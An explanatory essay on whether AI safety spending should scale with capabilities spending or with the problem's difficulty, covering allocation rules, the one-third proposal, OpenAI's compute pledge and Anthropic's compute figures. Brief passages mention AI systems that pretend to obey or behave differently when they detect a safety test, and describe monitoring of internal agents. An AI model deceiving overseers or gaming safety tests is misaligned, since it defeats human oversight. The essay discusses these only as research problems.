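# Should AI safety effort scale with capabilities effort or with the difficulty of the problem?

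## What is being measured, and the rules under debate

AI safety research tries to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence systems. A much larger body of work, capabilities research, tries to make those systems better at reasoning, writing software and carrying out long tasks without help. The two often take place inside the same companies and compete for the same engineers and chips. People who run laboratories, fund research or write regulation therefore have to decide how much safety work is enough, and whether that amount grows with capabilities work or depends on something else, such as how hard it is to make a powerful system safe.

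Safety effort means the people, money, time or compute (processing time on the chips that train and run AI models) that go into making AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. Capabilities effort means the same resources when they go into making AI systems more able. The safety-to-capabilities ratio divides safety effort by capabilities effort, both in the same unit, while the safety share divides safety effort by some stated total. An imaginary laboratory with 940 capabilities researchers and 60 safety researchers has a safety share of 6% of research staff and a ratio of 60 to 940, or about 6.4%. Confusing the two does little harm when the numbers are this small, but the gap widens quickly as the share grows. If nothing else uses the resource, a safety share of one third is a ratio of 1 to 2, or 50%.

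Laboratories usually use compute for more than safety and capabilities research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and paying customers. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to publish such a breakdown every two weeks, and they give an invented example. In it, capabilities research takes 64% of compute, non-capabilities research 4%, classifiers that watch for misuse 4%, serving customers 19%, and serving customers whose conversations feed back into training 2%, while 7% sits idle. The safety share depends on which total is used and what counts as safety, as some calculations that are not in the proposal show. If only the non-capabilities research counts, safety gets 4% of all compute but about 6% of research compute, and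 the ratio of safety to capabilities is 1 to 16. If the misuse classifiers also count, the ratio doubles to 1 to 8.

### Where safety work ends

The classifiers are easy to sort because anyone can see what they do, but research is harder. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) find no consensus on what makes a topic part of the field. They argue that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems, a broad test that includes work on bias, privacy and misinformation. In practice, many safety researchers and organisations use a narrower definition, limited to catastrophic risks from future systems.

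Both of those tests classify a project by its purpose. In *Defining alignment research*, Richard Ngo distrusts that approach, at least for alignment research, the part of safety work that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A commenter on his post proposed that research counts as alignment when the researcher's main goal is to make AIs aligned, and as capabilities when it is to make them more capable. Ngo replied that this would count designing a training run for a new frontier model as alignment research if the designer did it to study the model's alignment. He would rather judge the research itself, by whether it examines a model's worst behaviour instead of its average performance and whether it tries to understand the model's internal workings. He also holds that most machine-learning research belongs in neither category because it improves performance on narrow tasks,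 and that published counts of alignment and capabilities researchers are therefore misleading. If he is right, the capabilities figure in the ratio is as doubtful as the safety figure.

Judging work by its effects is difficult because work on safety can also improve capabilities, and vice versa. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, give examples in both directions. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, makes a model more accurate and also improves several measures of robustness. In the other direction, developers train language models on human preferences partly for safety, but users prefer smarter models, so the training also makes the models smarter. Similarly, a model can become more truthful by being more honest or simply by knowing more. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore ask researchers to show that a method improves what they call a safety-capabilities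 ratio, which compares how much the method raises a safety score with how much it raises general ability, not how many people work on each.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely safety benchmarks track general capabilities. The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve ordinary capabilities benchmarks and extracted the single component that best explained the differences between models, which accounted for about 71% of the variance. MT-Bench, a conversation test that researchers use as a measure of alignment, had a correlation of 78.7% with that component, compared with an average of 67.5% for the capabilities benchmarks. So a laboratory could raise its score on this "alignment" measure just by training a bigger model. The models are from 2024 and earlier, and a correlation across models does not settle whether a particular piece of alignment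 research lowers risk, but a rising score is weak evidence that anyone did safety work.

Dean and Larsen stipulate that any compute with a positive effect on capabilities counts as capabilities compute, even if it also helps safety. They concede that a crisp definition is hard to give, but think this matters little as long as a company cannot use "non-capabilities" compute to greatly advance capabilities.

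The same staff doing the same work can produce different ratios, depending on which work counts as safety. Suppose that 20 of the imaginary laboratory's 60 safety researchers train models on human preferences, and that 40 of the people on its capabilities list work on bias and privacy. Under Dean and Larsen's convention, the 20 count as capabilities staff, so the ratio is 40 to 960, or 4.2%. Under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's test, the 40 count as safety staff, so the ratio is 100 to 900, or 11.1%.

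### Effort, output and outcome

Even if everyone agreed on the boundary, the count would still measure only inputs. Hendrycks and Mazeika list a safety team's inputs as its headcount, compute and budget for collecting data, among other things. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts people, and estimates about 600 full-time technical safety workers and 500 non-technical ones. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes the allocation of compute, another input, as a figure for the public to follow.

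Output is the findings and working methods that effort produces, and outcome is lower risk. Effort may produce no output, as when a team spends two years on an idea that turns out to be wrong. Output may also fail to lower risk, as when no company adopts a method that works, or when the method fixes the common failures but leaves the rare dangerous ones. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) emphasizes the rare ones. Capabilities researchers need to show that a system can do something, while safety researchers need to show that nobody can make it do something, even by trying hard. On that view, the 0.1% of cases that failed are more informative than a score of 99.9%.

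Effort can also be measured as a flow or a stock. A flow is an amount per period, such as 60 researchers this year or the compute in one of Dean and Larsen's fortnightly disclosures. A stock is the total accumulated over time, so if the laboratory keeps 60 safety researchers for ten years, it accumulates 600 researcher-years of safety work. The two measures can give very different ratios of safety to capabilities effort. If the laboratory has 940 capabilities researchers and 60 safety researchers this year, but had 490 and 10 in each of the previous nine years, the ratio of flows is 6.4%. The ratio of stocks is only 2.8%, or 150 researcher-years of safety work against 5,350 of capabilities work. Progress on a problem that takes a certain amount of knowledge to solve depends on the stock, but pledges and headlines are mostly about the flow.

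### Five rules

People who say how much safety effort is enough are usually applying one of these rules, or a mixture:

- Ratio rule: keep safety effort at a fixed proportion of capabilities effort.
- Difficulty rule: do as much safety work as the problem's difficulty demands.
- Deadline rule: do as much as the time left allows before dangerous systems exist.
- Next-dollar rule: spend on safety until the next dollar no longer pays for itself.
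- Result rule: keep working until someone has shown that the system meets a required standard.

All five rules have current or recent advocates, or at least writers who supply the reasoning for them. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) asks for a quarter of compute to go to safety once models reach 205 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and for a larger share as capabilities rise further. The post puts the strongest public model at 169. This is a ratio rule with a rising ratio, which would also make sense if the safety tax (required safety effort as a percentage of capabilities effort) goes up with capability.

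The natural starting point for the difficulty rule is a 2014 post by Owen Cotton-Barratt for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It treats a problem as unsolved until the total resources spent on it reach a threshold, and as solved from then on. It also compares problems by their benefits and costs, which is the basis for the next-dollar rule.

The deadline rule draws on the observation in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if capabilities advance twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to work with AI systems at any given level before better ones replace them. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues for starting early, other things equal, because nobody knows when a given risk will arrive, extra work brings diminishing returns, and more people will probably work on the risk later. The result rule fits the argument in *Epistemic Norms for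 AI Safety and Alignment Research* that a safety claim is a conjecture that must survive severe tests.

Suppose the imaginary laboratory doubles its capabilities staff from 940 to 1,880. Suppose also that the safety problem takes 600 researcher-years, which 60 people can complete in the ten years before the deadline.

Under the ratio rule, the laboratory needs 120 safety researchers. The difficulty rule still requires 600 researcher-years, because hiring capabilities researchers has not made the problem harder. Under the deadline rule, the number of safety researchers depends on the date. If the deadline stays ten years off, 60 are still enough. If the extra capabilities staff bring it forward to eight years, the laboratory needs 75, and if they bring it forward to five, it needs 120, the same number as under the ratio rule. The two rules agree only if doubling the capabilities staff halves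 the time, and if 120 people can do in five years what 60 do in ten. The second condition fails for serial work, where each step has to wait for the one before.

The next-dollar rule gives no headcount until somebody puts a value on the harm that one more researcher would avert. Under this rule, doubling the capabilities staff affects the safety headcount only to the extent that it changes that value. The result rule gives no headcount either, because five hundred people might fail the test that thirty could pass.

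### Unknown difficulty and diminishing returns

The 600 researcher-years were an invention, and the real figure could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred in either direction. Cotton-Barratt's post is about problems of this sort, where people do not know the difficulty even to an order of magnitude. He suggests approximating such ignorance with a log-uniform belief, which gives every doubling of the unknown quantity, within a range, the same probability. If the difficulty lies somewhere between x and y, the chance that z units of work will be enough is

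log(z/x) / log(y/x).

Suppose the safety problem needs between 100 and 102,400 researcher-years of work (the numbers are again only an illustration). That range contains ten doublings, and suppose the required amount is equally likely to fall in each. A total of 600 researcher-years then has about a 26% chance of being enough, and 1,200 has about a 36% chance. The increase from 600 to 1,200 adds ten percentage points for 600 more researcher-years, but the next ten points require another 1,200. In general, the chance that one more unit of work solves the problem is inversely proportional to the total, so it halves when the total doubles. If the first 600 researcher-years have not solved the problem, and a solution would have been recognised, the chance that the next 600 succeed rises from 10% to about 13%, because the possibilities that required less work have been ruled out.

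Cotton-Barratt does not claim that anyone's beliefs are exactly flat. For instance, a slow but certain method would create a spike in probability at the top of the range. As a rough test of deep ignorance, he suggests that no tenfold range should hold more than 30% of the probability. The example above puts 33% in each, which is slightly overconfident by his standard.

Log-uniform belief concerns a single problem before anyone has solved it. Diminishing returns, where each further unit of effort adds less than the one before, can also appear as researchers solve different problems across a field, because they tend to take the easier ones first. In a follow-up post, Cotton-Barratt argues that output in such fields tends to grow with the logarithm of resources. His example is medical research. If funding grows by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, each 3% increase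 in funding adds about 0.6 months. At that rate, doubling funding would add about 14 months (a calculation not in his post), and the next 14 months would require another doubling, at twice the cost.

He offers this as a good first approximation over a reasonable range, and expects returns to be better at the start of a field and worse near its end. He cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which found that output grows with the logarithm of resources in mature fields and with their square root in new ones, where four times the resources give twice the output. AI safety is young enough that the square root may be the better guess. Some work hardly has diminishing returns at all. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of paying people to haul trash out of a backyard, where the cost is roughly proportional to the amount of trash.

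Additional safety effort can also remain just as valuable when it produces smaller improvements. Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability in nines, where a 99% chance of avoiding failure is two nines and 99.9% is three. Under the simplifying assumption that an existential catastrophe strikes at random at a constant rate, each extra nine cuts the chance of permanent failure tenfold and makes civilisation last ten times as long on average. A third nine might therefore take far more effort than the second and still be worth pursuing.

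## The call to spend a third of AI research budgets on safety

In October 2023, a week before governments met in Britain for the first AI Safety Summit, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton et al., 2023) put a number on the ratio rule by asking large technology companies and public funders to spend "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" on "safety and ethical use". Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton won a Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on deep learning, the technique behind current AI systems. Their 22 co-authors included another Turing winner, Andrew Yao, and the psychologist and Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman.

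The fraction applies to each organization's own budget for AI research and development, whether it is a company that trains large models or a government agency that funds AI research at universities. Bengio and colleagues listed five problems that need work: overseeing systems that can produce false but convincing output, making them behave predictably in new situations, understanding their inner workings, detecting hazardous capabilities early, and preparing for failures known only from theory, such as a system that pretends to obey.

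When *Science* published a revised version in May 2024, titled *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, the list had grown to nine. One addition was inclusive AI development, which means reducing bias and accounting for the values of many populations. Another was resilience, which means defending society against cyberattacks, influence campaigns and biological threats that AI makes easier. The minimum was still a third, but the money was now for "addressing the above R&D challenges and ensuring AI safety and ethical use". The longer list makes a third easier to reach, since a company can count its bias team and some of its cybersecurity work toward the minimum.

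Scientists from China, North America and Europe asked for the same minimum in the same month. Bengio, Yao, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University had brought them together at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, and their joint statement appears in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). They called on leading developers to commit at least a third of their AI research and development spending to AI safety. The paper also counted spending on ethical use towards the third, but the statement does not, and its Chinese text counts only safety research. The scientists also said government agencies should fund academic and non-profit research on AI safety and governance "in at least the same proportion".

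### Parity and "comparable" funding

Bengio and Hinton may have been asking for less than before when they called for a third. *Bengio, Hinton and others call for more enforcement, spending on AI safety* (Hemmadi, 2023) reported that they had previously argued for a ratio as high as one to one. Hinton said something close to this in 2023 at Collision, a technology conference in Toronto. According to Gulf Times' *Call for balance between making AI smarter and safer*, he described 99 very smart people trying to make AI better and one trying to stop it taking over, and suggested that "maybe you want to be more balanced", which need not mean equal. In July 2023, Bengio asked the US Senate for investment on the scale of the space program, without giving a ratio (*Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, 2023).

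Both versions of the paper describe a third as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". But if the other two thirds go to capabilities, safety gets only half as much. The two amounts would be roughly equal only if capabilities research also got about a third and the rest went to research that is neither. This would be possible if, as Richard Ngo thinks, most machine-learning research belongs in neither category. It would not be possible at Dean and Larsen's invented company, where nearly all research compute goes to capabilities. Perhaps "comparable" only means of the same order of magnitude, which would include a ratio of 1 to 2 but not 1 to 99.

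### Where the number comes from

Neither version contains a calculation for the one-third figure. In *Science*, the sentence cites only a 2021 paper on unsolved problems in machine-learning safety by Dan Hendrycks and three colleagues. In the 2023 version, the same citation came one sentence later, after the words "Addressing these problems", so it probably supports the list of problems rather than the number.

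Bengio and colleagues' call for a third is a judgment about priorities, and their argument for it does not depend on a model of risk. The call begins "Given the stakes". They estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications are about safety, and argue that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early. They add that safety problems are unlikely to disappear as systems become more capable, and that more research may make progress because there has been comparatively little of it. Jan Brauner, a co-author, complained in a University of Oxford (2024) announcement that the AI world pursues capabilities "with safety and ethics as an afterthought". These are good reasons for spending much more than 1–3%, but they would support a fifth or a half about as well as a third.

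Bengio has also compared AI with medicine. In a *Nature* news item excerpted in Lifeboat Foundation's *The world's week on AI safety*, he points out that society already asks drug companies to spend "a huge chunk of their money" to prove that their products are not toxic. Regulators ask these companies for evidence rather than a percentage of their budgets, so the companies spend whatever the evidence costs. The comparison is therefore a better argument for the result rule, which Bengio also supports, than for a fixed share.

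It is possible to write down assumptions under which a third is exactly right, although neither paper does so. Suppose that the value of AI to society is

C^a × (S/d)^b,

where C is capabilities effort, S is safety effort, d is the difficulty of the safety problem, and a and b are positive constants. If C and S come out of one fixed budget, the best safety share is b/(a + b). That equals one third when a is twice b, or in other words when 1% more capabilities effort adds twice as much value as 1% more safety effort. The difficulty d does not appear in the answer. A harder problem makes everyone worse off but leaves the best division of the budget unchanged. The formula assumes, however, that more safety effort always helps a little and that the problem is never finished, which is a strange assumption for anyone who thinks there is a definite solution to find.

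### The case for a simple number

The one-third figure was easy to report. Carrier Management (2023) opened its news story with it, and VentureBeat put it first in a list of the paper's proposals. A demand for "as much safety research as the problem requires" would have been harder to report and much harder to check. An outsider can check whether a company meets a fixed share by comparing its safety spending with its total AI research budget, provided that companies publish both figures and define safety the same way.

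Setting safety spending as a share of research budgets also suits an industry in which nobody wants to slow down alone. Bengio and colleagues worry that, without breakthroughs in safety, developers must either risk building unsafe systems or fall behind competitors who take more risks. Suppose one laboratory spends $9 billion a year on AI research and its rival spends $6 billion, with almost nothing going to safety at either. If only the larger one moves a third of its budget to safety, it has $6 billion left for capabilities, the same as its rival. If both do, they have $6 billion and $4 billion left, so the larger one still outspends its rival by 3 to 2. Requiring a flat $3 billion from each would leave them with $6 billion and $3 billion, a ratio of 2 to 1, so the smaller laboratory would have good reason to refuse. Neither rule would stop a third laboratory that never joins from gaining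 on both.

For the $9 billion laboratory, a third is $3 billion a year. Goldberg (2026) quotes Hinton as saying that 99% of corporate investment goes into making models smarter and 1% into safety. At that rate, the laboratory now spends $90 million on safety. Reaching $3 billion within the same budget would mean spending 33 times as much on safety and cutting capabilities from $8.91 billion to $6 billion. To reach a third without cutting capabilities, the laboratory would need to spend about $4.5 billion on safety, which would bring its total research budget to about $13.4 billion.

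### Relabelling, absorption and difficulty

The cheapest way to reach $3 billion is to relabel existing work. The laboratory may already spend $2 billion on making its products more reliable, blocking abusive requests, reducing bias and defending against hackers. With some effort, its accountants could classify most of that spending under the nine-item list without anyone moving to different work.

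One reply is to define safety work more strictly and send in auditors. Bengio and colleagues want external auditors to have on-site access from the start of a model's development, but to look for dangerous capabilities rather than check the accounts. Dean and Larsen's convention, which counts any work that helps capabilities as capabilities work, would exclude much of the relabelled work, along with some genuine safety work. The target can also work despite a good deal of cheating. If half of the $3 billion were relabelled product work, the other half would still be about 17 times the $90 million.

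It is less clear whether anyone could spend the money well. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts roughly 600 full-time technical safety workers, so this one laboratory's $3 billion would come to $5 million a year for each of them. In the *Science* version, Bengio and colleagues say that investment in training the most advanced models is tripling each year. If research budgets grew that fast, the laboratory's safety budget would reach $27 billion after two years. It is hard to believe that any field could train good researchers that quickly, and funding that grows faster than the supply of researchers tends to go to weak projects.

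But the laboratory does not have to hire from those 600 people. It already employs capabilities researchers with many of the skills that safety research needs, and it could move some of them to safety work. Much of the money would also go on compute, which safety experiments need. This point is weaker, because Bengio and colleagues themselves warn that using more computing power to train bigger models will not solve the safety problems, and good ideas may be scarcer than compute.

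They suggest that governments use prizes and advance market commitments, which are promises to pay for something that does not exist yet. A public agency could set aside a third of its AI research budget for these and pay out only when somebody delivered.

Even if researchers can absorb the money, each extra dollar will produce less research. If output grows with the square root of resources, as Cotton-Barratt reports for new fields, 33 times the money gives a little under six times the output. The added spending would produce less per dollar than the first $90 million, but it may still be cheap if the extra research prevents a catastrophe. The absorption objection is mainly a reason to phase the minimum in over several years while the field trains people. It does not show that a third is too high as an eventual target.

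A more fundamental objection is that the required share is one third however difficult the safety problem is. Suppose that $3 billion of good work would solve the whole problem. The imaginary laboratory would finish within a year and then go on spending a third of its budget on safety indefinitely. If the problem needed $300 billion, the same laboratory would take a century at a constant budget, which is probably far too long.

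Bengio and colleagues would answer that they ask for *at least* a third, and that they do not expect the money to be enough. They write that nobody knows whether technical work can solve the problems in time, and that "extreme governance measures" would be needed if safety stays too difficult. They also want regulations that tighten automatically when AI reaches capability milestones and relax if progress is slow, and they want developers to have to prove that their plans keep risk within acceptable limits. So in the full proposal, the minimum only ensures that many people work on the problem, and other measures deal with the possibility that it turns out to be hard.

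An easy problem is different, because the call sets no point at which the spending should stop. If preparing too early does much less harm than being unprepared, some waste is tolerable. But that argument supports any generous minimum, including a tenth, which is also generous compared with 1%. The same share would be right for both easy and hard problems only under assumptions like those in the formula above, which Bengio and colleagues do not make.

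### After the call

The calls of 2023 were not binding. A few months earlier, OpenAI had promised 20% of its compute to one safety programme, a smaller share of a different resource. In January 2026, Hinton was still complaining to Goldberg that corporate investment was split 99 to 1. At Collision, he had used the same ratio to describe the split of people, so the numbers may be more a figure of speech than a measurement. If they are even roughly right, companies as a group were still spending far less than a third on safety over two years after the calls. A small company could still have its own minimum for safety spending if the industry-wide share were 1%, and that figure does not cover government spending.

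In July 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) set out a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Seven of the fourteen members of its steering committee, including Bengio, co-wrote the 2023 paper. The aim, according to the executive summary, is to drive public and private investment in safety research "so that it keeps pace with capabilities advancement". The summary sets no minimum share for safety, and the contributors present the Consensus as a statement of scientific priorities, "not a policy document".

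"Keeps pace" could call for a fixed ratio of safety spending to capabilities spending without specifying the ratio. If the $9 billion laboratory multiplied both parts of its budget by five, safety would go from $90 million to $450 million and capabilities from $8.91 billion to about $44.6 billion. Safety spending would have grown as fast as capabilities spending, but its share would still be 1%. The phrase could also mean that knowledge of how to make systems safe has to keep pace, and the spending needed for that could be well below or well above a third of the budget.

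The contributors seem to have the second reading in mind, since they complain that capabilities, deployment and revenues are rising faster than "our ability to measure and manage risks". Besides more research money, they want stronger incentives for developers to use existing methods, which they think could have prevented many recent incidents. They consider the science of keeping child sexual abuse material out of AI systems fairly mature, and see standards and adoption as the main obstacles. But they call for new research on models that can recognise a safety test and behave differently during it. A laboratory could spend a third of its research budget on that problem and still release products without existing safeguards.

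## Safety's share of the work at OpenAI, Anthropic and in outside counts

In July 2023, three months before the call for a third, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had "secured to date", over four years, to the alignment of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, according to Gan. Because the pledge covered only compute secured to date, it was a fixed amount rather than a share of everything OpenAI would go on to use, and the company's total compute kept growing.

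Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute at the time and set 20 aside. If the total triples every year, those 20 units are 6.7% of it after one year, 2.2% after two and 0.7% after three. To keep safety's share at a fifth, the company would have to raise the 20 units to 60 after one year and 180 after two.

OpenAI actually grew faster than that. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which calls its own estimates tentative, the company had the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. If the first figure is close to what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, the pledge was worth about 20,000 chips, which is 5% of the compute it had at the end of 2024 and 1.2% of what it had at the end of 2025. The real baseline may be higher, since "secured" could include chips that OpenAI had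 ordered but not yet received. But even if it had already secured everything it would be using at the end of 2024, a fifth of that is 80,000 chips, still less than 5% of the total a year later. (The percentages are calculations from Epoch AI's estimates, and OpenAI has not endorsed them.)

The phrase "over four years" is also ambiguous. OpenAI may have meant to reserve a fifth of its 2023 chips for the whole period, or to provide a fixed amount of computation, equal to one year's use of those reserved chips, spread over the four years as it liked. The second promise is a quarter the size of the first, and it takes a smaller share of OpenAI's compute the longer the company waits. In the tripling example, OpenAI could do nothing for three years and then deliver the whole amount with 0.7% of its compute in the fourth.

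The programme lasted less than a year. Jan Leike, who led it with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote on X that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported that the team had never received the promised compute and that the company had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to Leike that he was right and that the company had a lot more to do, but did not mention the 20% pledge. The pledge was so loose that it is hard to say at what point OpenAI would have broken it.

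The shrinking percentage is a defect only if safety effort should scale with capabilities effort. If it should scale with the difficulty of the problem, 20 units might be enough however much compute the capabilities teams have, and promising a fixed amount is sensible for a problem of fixed size. But a fifth of the compute a company owned in July 2023 is an odd estimate of that size.

### One week at Anthropic

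In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that about 6% of the AI research compute it used during one week in July had gone to safety work, Soni (2026) reported for Reuters in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. For research carried out by AI itself, the share was 12%. If both figures are right, AI systems used at most half of the research compute that week. At half, their safety work would account for the whole 6%, leaving no safety compute for research carried out by people.

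Producing such a figure requires labeling each job that runs on the chips as safety or capabilities. Gan says Anthropic used "best-effort labels for one week". When work advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability, which is why the company calls the estimate conservative. Dean and Larsen's convention is stricter. A project that was mostly about safety but made the model slightly better would presumably count as safety work for Anthropic and as capabilities work for them. Under their convention, the 6% could only stay the same or fall.

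News reports also labeled the figures differently. Ghaffary wrote in Bloomberg's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that between 6% and 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went toward "safety monitoring". This wording substitutes all compute for research compute and narrows safety work to monitoring. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) described the 12% as the share of research compute used for AI-driven research, which is not a measure of safety work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* agrees with Reuters, and that reading is probably correct. Reporters interpreted one published number in three different ways, so a regulator could not rely on a press release for definitions.

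Anthropic also warned that compute is an imperfect measure of its investment in safety, because some safety research depends more on people than on chips. For example, if 20% of a laboratory's researchers work on safety, and the average capabilities researcher uses four times as much compute as the average safety researcher, safety gets only 5.9% of the compute. A figure of 6% therefore does not show whether Anthropic has few or many safety researchers. A staff count for the same week would help more than a more precise compute figure.

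A safety share measured over a single week can also mislead. Suppose a laboratory's safety teams use 6 units of compute every week, and its capabilities teams use 94 units while they train a large model and 44 when they do not. The safety share rises from 6% during the training run to 12% after it, even though the safety teams use the same amount of compute. A company that chooses which week to publish can pick one that gives the share it prefers. The fortnightly disclosures that Dean and Larsen want would mostly prevent this, and would also show whether 6% was typical.

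### Counting publications

Outsiders cannot see a laboratory's compute, but they can read its publications. Bengio and colleagues' figure of 1–3% covers the whole AI literature, whereas *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) tracks how safety's share of published work changed at three leading laboratories. It uses 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. Gemini Flash, a language model, estimated from each title the probabilities that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. The study then rounded each safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve over time for each company.

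Safety's share rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at DeepMind, but fell at Anthropic. The decline surprised the author, who nevertheless calls it "very robust" and concludes that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company mostly dates from 2023.

The data don't fully support that conclusion. The author concedes that Anthropic may be doing as much safety research as ever, and that the people who build products such as its coding assistant may simply have begun to publish more. Their posts would lower safety's share because the count gives a product announcement the same weight as a year's work on alignment. The count includes an average of about six OpenAI posts a year, so reclassifying one typically moves that year's share by 17 percentage points. Rounding adds another error. If the model gives a title a 45% chance of being about safety, 30% capabilities and 25% other, the count records the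 post as not about safety, even though safety is the most likely topic.

Comparing the companies is even riskier, because a paper in DeepMind's index is very different from a post on OpenAI's front page. The author thinks the DeepMind figure reflects researchers' time better than the other two, and suggests counting preprints (papers that researchers put online before peer review) for every company. This would make the units more alike, but the count would still miss safety work that a company keeps to itself and give a short note the same weight as a project that took ten people a year.

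### Counting people

A headcount is closer to what most people mean when they ask how much work goes into safety. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates the full-time staff of each organisation in the field and adds them up, giving about 600 technical and 500 non-technical workers. Including the non-technical staff, most of whom work on policy and governance, nearly doubles the total.

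The number of capabilities researchers is much harder to estimate. Many safety organisations describe themselves with the word "safety", but people who make AI systems more capable have no similar label. A count might include only those who train the largest models, or also the engineers who keep the chips running, the contractors who write training data, and academics who publish on neural networks. Hinton's rhetorical ratio of 99 to 1 would imply 59,400 capabilities researchers for the 600 technical safety workers.

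Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 people worldwide do machine-learning research. If all of them count as capabilities researchers, the ratio of technical safety workers to capabilities researchers is 0.6%. If Ngo is right that most such research belongs in neither category, and only one in five of these people makes general-purpose systems more able, the ratio is 3%. Adding the 500 non-technical safety workers makes it 5.5%. The narrowest count of safety workers and the broadest count of capabilities researchers support the claim that safety is badly neglected, but a change in definitions could make the ratio appear to improve even if the number of people doing each kind of work stayed the same.

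A headcount also gives a new graduate the same weight as the head of a research team, and it doesn't measure how much compute either of them can use. Leike complained that his team did not have enough chips, and adding researchers would have left fewer for each of them.

### How far one figure can move

The effect of the definitions is clearest when they are applied to the same work. Anthropic's week is a good example because the company's share of research compute is public and other documents give a rough idea of the rest.

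Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving its models in 2025, with a larger share going to research the year before. For Anthropic, Gan uses the company's registration statement, which companies file with the US financial regulator before selling shares to the public. Paying customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, so at least 73% went to research, model development, internal use and free users. Outsiders can't separate these four uses, and the percentages are shares of spending, not of chips. The figures for the two companies are still good enough to try out research shares of 50% and 73%.

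Anthropic also has not published a figure for the work that served safety and capability equally. The table shows safety's share of the same week under different counting conventions, assuming that this work took 10% of research compute, on top of the 6% that clearly went to safety. All rows except the first are hypothetical calculations.

| Way of counting the same week | Safety share |
|---|---|
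| Clear safety work, out of research compute (Anthropic's estimate) | 6% |
| Clear safety work, out of all compute, if research uses 73% | 4.4% |
| Clear safety work, out of all compute, if research uses 50% | 3% |
| Clear safety work plus half of the shared work, out of research compute | 11% |
| Clear safety work plus all of the shared work, out of research compute | 16% |

The highest figure is more than five times the lowest, but none is near a third. A laboratory would therefore fall short of the third demanded in *Science* whichever definition it used, unless the shared work is far larger than 10%. The choice of definition could easily decide whether the laboratory meets a target of 5% or 10%.

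Part of the variation disappears if the target is a ratio of safety to capabilities instead of a share of a total. With 6% of research compute on safety and 94% on capabilities, the ratio is about 1 to 16 however much compute goes to customers. Safety's share of all compute would fall whenever the company bought chips to serve new customers, even if both kinds of research stayed the same. Both measures still depend on how shared work is counted. If all of it counts as safety, the ratio is about 1 to 5.

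Monitoring is hard to classify. In August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents working on its main internal platform at any one time, and a monitor checked every action before an agent carried it out. A second system reviewed the agents' work afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Monitoring is safety effort because it makes serious harm less likely. But it is also a running cost of capabilities research, and it grows with the number of agents whether or not anyone learns how to make a more powerful system safe. An agreement that counted monitoring toward a safety target would reward necessary work, but it would also let the company reach the target without any new safety research.

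### What an audit would need

The laboratories do not yet keep accounts that show safety's share of the work. In a passage of its registration statement that Gan quotes, Anthropic says it plans and assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". This is reasonable for a business that moves chips between training, research and customers from day to day, but it means that the 6% figure had to be worked out separately and that an auditor could not reproduce it from the ledgers.

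The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and proposes policy, has tried to fill the gap. One of its posts, dated 10 November 2026, describes verified disclosures of compute allocation as "a promising first step toward pacing the frontier", and Dean and Larsen worked out a method a week later. Each company would keep a database of all the compute it uses, measured in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour). Each entry would record the type of work (research, serving customers, internal use or monitoring) and details such as who ran it, on which chips, with which model and on what data. Because new chips do far more work per hour than old ones, the company would weight the hours by type of chip. It would then sort the workloads into capabilities and non-capabilities and publish the totals.

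Auditors would first have to verify the company's total computing power. A company that left a rented data centre out of its database could run capabilities research there and overstate safety's share. Outside parties can help check the total because chips have to be bought and powered, and a cloud provider can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. But Gan points out that it is harder to tell safety research from capabilities research. Both run much the same calculations on the same chips. To distinguish them, auditors would have to go inside the company, sample the logged jobs, and compare the labels with the code, the data and what the researchers did with the results.

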